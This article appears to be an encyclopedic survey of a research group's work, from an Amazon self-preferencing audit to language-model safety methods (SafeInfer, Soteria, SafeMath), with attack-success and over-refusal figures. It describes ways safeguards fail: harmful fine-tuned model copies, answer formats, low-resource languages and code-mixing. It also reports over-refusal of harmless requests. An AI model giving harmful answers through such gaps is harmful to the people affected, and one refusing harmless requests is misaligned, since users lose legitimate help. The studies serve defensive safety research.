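Amazon runs a marketplace for other companies and also sells products under its own brands, such as AmazonBasics and Solimo. In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) asked whether Amazon's recommendations favour these private-label products. They studied two kinds of recommendation on Amazon's Indian site. "Customers who viewed this item also viewed", which they called organic, reflects what shoppers look at. "Sponsored products related to this item" consists of advertisements.

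Their program started from one product page and followed recommendations from page to page until it found no new products. It collected 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. The team then built one network from the organic recommendations and another from the sponsored ones. In each network, products are nodes, and a link runs from product A to product B if A's page recommends B. The team treated the organic network as the neutral standard.

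Amazon's own products were only 1.5% of the backpacks and 0.3% of the batteries. The table shows how many pages recommended the average product.

| | Backpacks, organic | Backpacks, sponsored | Batteries, organic | Batteries, sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own products | 45 | 164 | 46 | 520 |
| Other products | 34 | 52 | 11 | 9 |

A recommendation on a popular page is worth more than one on a page nobody visits, so the team also simulated a shopper. At each step the shopper follows a recommendation with a probability of 85%, preferring those near the front of the list, and otherwise jumps to another product, more often a popular one. A product's exposure is the share of steps the shopper spends on its page. Amazon's batteries received nearly 25% of all exposure in the sponsored network, 160% more than in the organic one. For the market as a whole, the team measured

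exposure bias = Σ Eₛ(i) × log(Eₛ(i) / Eₒ(i))

where Eₛ(i) and Eₒ(i) are the sponsored and organic exposure of product i. The result is 0 if the two networks give every product the same exposure. It was 2.19 for batteries and 1.27 for backpacks.

This figure alone does not show favouritism, because any system of paid advertising gives a few products more exposure and the rest less. Amazon's products might also be better or more popular. The team therefore estimated how the number of recommendations depends on brand, customer ratings, number of reviews and type of seller. With the other factors held equal, an Amazon backpack got about 17% fewer organic recommendations than a competitor's but twice as many sponsored ones. An Amazon battery got 2.6 times as many organic recommendations and 15 times as many sponsored ones. For backpacks, having Amazon handle the seller's deliveries had an even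 larger effect than brand, tripling the number of sponsored recommendations.

The organic network may not be neutral because, as Dash and colleagues point out, advertisements bring clicks and sales that influence later organic recommendations. If this effect had already helped Amazon's products, the comparison understates the bias. The audit also covers only two product categories in one country, viewed from one account.

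The team also could not see why Amazon's products got so many of the places. Whether Amazon's brands pay for them or get them free is not public. Amazon told the US Congress that it allots the space according to what customers will find most helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it uses the space itself. Mukherjee and his co-authors later examined Amazon's voice assistant Alexa (2022) and its sponsored search results (2024), according to IIT Kharagpur's *Publications*.

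### Public views

Mukherjee's most specific proposals to platforms appear in these co-authored papers. In the Amazon audit, he and his co-authors write that one of the best policies would be to "raise the 'curtain' over the black-box algorithms". They want marketplaces to disclose how they place sponsored recommendations. They accept that advertisements will differ from organic recommendations, but suggest limiting the difference.

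They are more cautious about fear speech. In 2023 they warned that platforms might not be able to ban it directly, and recommended counter-arguments, fact-checking and campaigns that teach users to question what they receive. In 2021 they had also proposed rewards for people who post conciliatory messages, and a detector that would run on the user's own phone, since WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from reading messages. The detector is the least convincing of these ideas, because about half the messages their best classifier flagged were not fear speech, even in a collection where a quarter of the messages were. Fear speech is presumably much rarer in ordinary conversations, so most of the detector's warnings there would be false.

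Mukherjee notes on his homepage that The New York Times covered the 2023 study in "Few Are Addressing One of Social Media's Greatest Perils". He has also spoken to the companies concerned, for example at a 2021 Facebook workshop on putting ethics into practice.

His textbook, *AI and Ethics* (2023), grew out of a graduate course for which Google had given him an award in 2019. It has chapters on discrimination and fairness, algorithmic decisions, content governance, and interpretable models. According to the publisher's synopsis, the book aims to raise awareness of the "immediate moral and legal repercussions" of AI, and its main topics include the governance of platform companies. IOP Publishing (2023) listed similar topics for an online talk about the book that October, along with the balance between regulation and innovation. His homepage, his CV, and the book's synopsis and chapter titles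 do not mention catastrophic risk from AI.

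## Experiments on the safety of language models since 2024

Most of the models that Mukherjee's group trained before 2023 were classifiers, which label people's posts. The group first became interested in large language models as possible replacements. The publication list at IIT Kharagpur includes a 2023 paper on how well they detect hate speech and a 2024 paper that evaluated ChatGPT with a set of tests for hate-speech detectors. But language models can also write the kind of text that the group had been finding on Gab and WhatsApp, and they suit experiments better than a platform does because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a safeguard.

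### Banerjee and Hazra

Somnath Banerjee and Rima Hazra wrote most of the group's safety papers with Mukherjee. Banerjee had worked on detecting abusive language in Bengali and other Indian languages before writing a thesis under Mukherjee, which he defended on 16 December 2025. The first part of the thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), is about helping models with specialised material such as software bug reports. The rest is about safety, as are four of the six papers he based it on.

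Hazra had published with Mukherjee since 2019, on links between scientific fields and on software bugs. In January 2024 Hazra, then in Singapore, released a study with Banerjee, Sayan Layek and Soujanya Poria on model editing, which changes particular facts in a language model without retraining it. They found that such edits can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Mukherjee was not an author, so the turn to safety began partly outside his own papers.

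In February 2024 Banerjee, Layek, Hazra and Mukherjee released TechHazardQA, a set of about 1,850 harmful requests on technological subjects, and reported that models' safeguards were less effective for some answer formats than for others. Hazra continued to work with Mukherjee after moving to Sofia and later back to Singapore. Microsoft employees co-wrote two of the papers that followed, and Mukherjee received a Microsoft Academic Partnership Grant in 2024.

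### How SafeInfer works

Developers usually make a model safer by training it further. *SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that acts at decoding time, while the model is producing its answer. The method combines two existing techniques, one that changes the model's internal state and one that changes its choice of words.

For the internal change, the team needed a "safety vector", a list of numbers that pushes the model towards safe answers. They wrote about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers to them, followed by one more question. They ran these through the model and recorded the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They averaged each head's output over all the prompts and added the averages together. When a user asks something, SafeInfer adds this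 vector, SV, to the model's hidden state h, the numbers that represent the text so far:

h′ = h + γ × SV

The team did this at the ninth layer, about a third of the way through the model, with γ at 0.5.

SafeInfer then adjusts the probabilities of the next token. For this the team trained a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, so that the copy tends to comply with harmful requests. Let M(x) be the probability that the model with the safety vector gives to token x, and U(x) the probability from the harmful copy. SafeInfer takes the larger of the two for each token, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and subtracts most of this from M:

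C(x) = max(M(x), U(x)) / Σ max(M(y), U(y))

score(x) = M(x) − λ × C(x)

The sum runs over all tokens y, and the team set λ to 0.99. Suppose someone makes a harmful request and there are only three possible first words. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| First word | M | U | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Sorry | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
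| The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

"Sure" was the most likely word and now ranks last, because the harmful copy gives it such a high probability. The scores can be negative because they only rank the words. If the two models give every word the same probability, as they might on a harmless request, C equals M. Every score is then 1% of the original probability, and the order stays the same.

### What SafeInfer achieved

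The team tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral, from the French company of the same name. They used five existing sets of harmful requests and a new one, HarmEval. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of requests to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Test set | Requests in set | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
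|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 200 | 12.5% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 29.5% |
| AdvBench | 500 | 20.0% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 49.1% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| NicheHazardQA | 388 | 31.6% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| TechHazardQA | 1,850 | 43.0% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| HarmEval | 550 | 21.6% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

SafeInfer made Llama 2 much safer, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to between a fifth and a half of the requests. With one of the answer formats from the February study, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 87% to 17%, while Mistral's fell only from 58% to 46%.

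Most of the improvement came from adjusting the probabilities. On NicheHazardQA, this alone lowered Llama 2's rate to 2.3%, while the safety vector alone left it at 19.9%. On TechHazardQA, the vector alone made Llama 2 slightly worse.

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on these tests, so the team also measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful. Llama 2's over-refusal rate rose from 17.8% to 20.1%, and Mistral's stayed at 5.2%. The paper defines this rate as the share of answers with "full compliance", presumably a mistake for full refusal. General ability hardly changed. Llama 2's score went from 46.9% to 46.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 22.3% to 22.1% on school arithmetic.

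GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. Four people with experience in AI safety checked 40% of the answers and agreed with GPT-4 more than 93% of the time, which supports its judgments for these two models. The HarmEval result is less reliable than the others because the examples for the safety vector and the harmful copy also came from HarmEval.

### Tests by other researchers

Comparisons between safety methods depend a good deal on who runs them. SafeInfer's main competitor in the paper was SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of words that begin a refusal or a warning. *SafeDecoding* (2024) gives attack success rates of nearly 0% for Llama 2 under six known attacks. Banerjee and colleagues measured rates of 5% to 22% for SafeDecoding under five attacks, compared with 0% to 7% for SafeInfer. They also found that it made Llama 2 refuse 80% of the harmless XSTest requests.

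An independent test of SafeInfer gave much less favourable results. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, applied it to two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran both versions on four test sets, for eight comparisons in all, and scored the answers with two automatic judges. With LlamaGuard 3 as judge, SafeInfer increased the share of safe answers in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 18 percentage points. With its successor, LlamaGuard 4, the share rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell in five, once by 22 points. Because the two judges' results differ so much, it is hard to tell whether SafeInfer made these models safer at all.

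The damage to their reasoning is clearer. The smaller model's score fell from 88.4% to 51.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 39.9% to 22.7% on difficult science questions. Kim and colleagues blame the change to the model's internal state, but the formula for scoring possible next digits could also damage reasoning. Suppose the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.50 and two wrong ones 0.30 and 0.20, while the harmful copy gives them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The scores are −0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, so the right digit comes last only because the harmful copy was more confident about it than the model was. One such error can make the answer to a long calculation wrong.

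Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method, and SafeInfer was not built for models that reason at length. They also describe the adjustment as simply subtracting the harmful copy's scores, so they may have used a different formula. Still, a loss of 37 points in mathematics is too large to ignore, and nothing in the original tests suggested it.

By mid-2026, researchers were testing decoding-time defences on much larger models. On Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, *SafeSpec* (2026) had an average attack success rate of 7%, compared with 22% for the strongest competing method in its tests. It also refused 10% of the XSTest requests used to measure over-refusal, compared with 42% for that method.

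### Soteria and the problem of many languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Bengali. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) identifies the attention heads that matter most in each language and changes only those.

To find the attention heads important for a task in each language, the team translated five simple tasks into each language, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word. They gave the model examples with the answers shuffled, which made the right answer less probable. Then they replaced one head's output with its usual output for that task and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. A head that restores much of that probability is important for the task in that language.

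The team again trained a harmful copy of the model. They subtracted the original's parameters from the copy's to find the changes that made it harmful, and kept only the changes belonging to the selected heads. They then subtracted a multiple of these changes from the original model. Unlike SafeInfer, Soteria changes the model permanently, but it alters only about 3% of the parameters.

They tested four open models in 12 languages. For a version that uses a single set of heads for all languages, they published the rates for each language. The table shows averages of these rates on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. "High-resource" languages have plenty of training text.

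| Model | High-resource (5 languages) | Medium-resource (4) | Low-resource (Bengali, Tamil, Telugu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 19% | 44% → 25% | 39% → 23% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 23% → 11% | 22% → 12% | 30% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30% → 16% | 29% → 23% | 12% → 3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 20% → 4% | 24% → 18% | 22% → 19% |

Safety improved unevenly across languages. Phi became much safer in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and German but barely safer in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Mistral's rates in those three languages may be low partly because it understands the requests poorly, as its starting rate for Telugu was only 5%. General ability was almost unchanged, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 73 to 72.9.

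The paper's text overstates the improvement in its results. It claims this version lowered the attack success rate in all the languages tested, but on XThreatBench, the team's own set of 3,000 requests, Phi's rate rose in five of the 12 languages, for instance from 5% to 16% in Thai. The text also describes the starting rates for low-resource languages on MultiJail as "often exceeding 60%", but the highest in the table is 52%.

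### Cultural harm

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' answers insult communities or repeat stereotypes about them. The tests covered 11 cultures, defined by language. The researchers took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had a language model without safety training turn them into harmful ones. They then filtered the results with GPT-4, a toxicity score and student annotators.

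The final "global" set has 814 questions, the same 74 for each culture. The "local" set has 348, written for particular cultures. The team tested nine open models, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, on both sets. Most did far worse on the local questions. Mistral gave harmful answers to 72% of those and 18% of the global ones. For Llama 3, the figures were 83% and 35%.

The team then used two methods to train three of the models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. DPO trains the model to favour the better answer, and ORPO also penalises the worse one. The table shows the results for single questions from the local set.

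| Model | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |

ORPO worked very well, but DPO made Phi considerably worse. The paper's introduction reports Mistral's improvement as a drop from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the second figure comes from the global set. The rate on the local set fell to 2.35%, so the introduction slightly understates the improvement.

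The average rate of harmful answers on the global set, 27% over the nine models, is more puzzling. The team says it kept only the questions that most of the models had answered harmfully, so the average should be above 50%. Perhaps the models answered differently the second time, or the first round of judging was stricter. The figures for single cultures are also rough, and those for Russian seem to rest on only 11 local questions.

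### SafeMath

Children use chatbots for homework, and an arithmetic word problem can contain a harmful story. In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from a standard set of school arithmetic, making the stories harmful but keeping the numbers the same, to produce about 1,920 problems. The model should solve each one without repeating the harmful story in its explanation, so a refusal would be a failure.

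Their method again adds vectors to the hidden state. One vector comes from the differences between safe and unsafe answers, and the other from the differences between correct and incorrect solutions. At every layer l, the new state is

h′ = h + α × (mathematics vector) + β × (safety vector)

and the method then rescales h′ to the length of h. Accuracy rose in all five models:

| Model | Before | With a request for safe answers | With SafeMath |
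|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath 8B | 84.9% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| LlamaMath 70B | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2Math 7B | 78.2% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.7% | 49.0% | 79.6% |

Just asking the largest model for safe answers did nearly as well. The team also tried 16 combinations of α and β and reports the best one, apparently chosen and tested on the same problems, which makes small gains look better than they are. DeepSeekMath's 1.3-point gain amounts to 25 problems.

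Safety, the main purpose, improved only modestly. An automatic judge scored the answers as safer in most categories of harm. But when six students checked LlamaMath's answers to 200 problems, they rated 40.5% safe before and only 50% after.

### Models still untested

These studies used only open models, which anyone can download, and most of the models have 13 billion parameters or fewer. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Outsiders could not apply SafeInfer, Soteria or SafeMath to those, because these methods need access to a model's internal state or parameters. The cultural questions need no such access, so anyone could put them to a commercial chatbot.

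Small open models are still worth studying because people run them on their own computers, without the filters that a company can add to its chatbot. But success on Llama 2 is weak evidence about a much more capable model with different safety training, especially after the results with DeepSeek-R1.

### How far the group has turned to safety

The publication list at IIT Kharagpur gives a rough measure of the change. The table sorts the papers by title and leaves out books.

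| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment of language models | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Hate speech, abuse and counterspeech | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Bias, diversity and audits of platforms | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 18 | 13 |

The count of zero for 2024 is misleading because the group released three of the four 2025 papers that year, before their conference publication. The three safety papers from 2026 are SafeMath, AURA (another alignment technique), and a study of how code-mixing (using two or more languages together) weakens safeguards.

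Safety is a substantial new subject, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the papers in either year. The move to language models in general is much larger. Two of the 16 titles from 2023 mention language models, compared with seven of the 13 from 2026, counting models that also handle images. Several of these seven continue the older research with such models, for instance by using them to find hateful memes.

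Mukherjee's homepage describes his field as content governance, which fits these proportions. The description may also be out of date, since in late December 2025 the page's news for the year listed only three accepted papers and left out SafeInfer.
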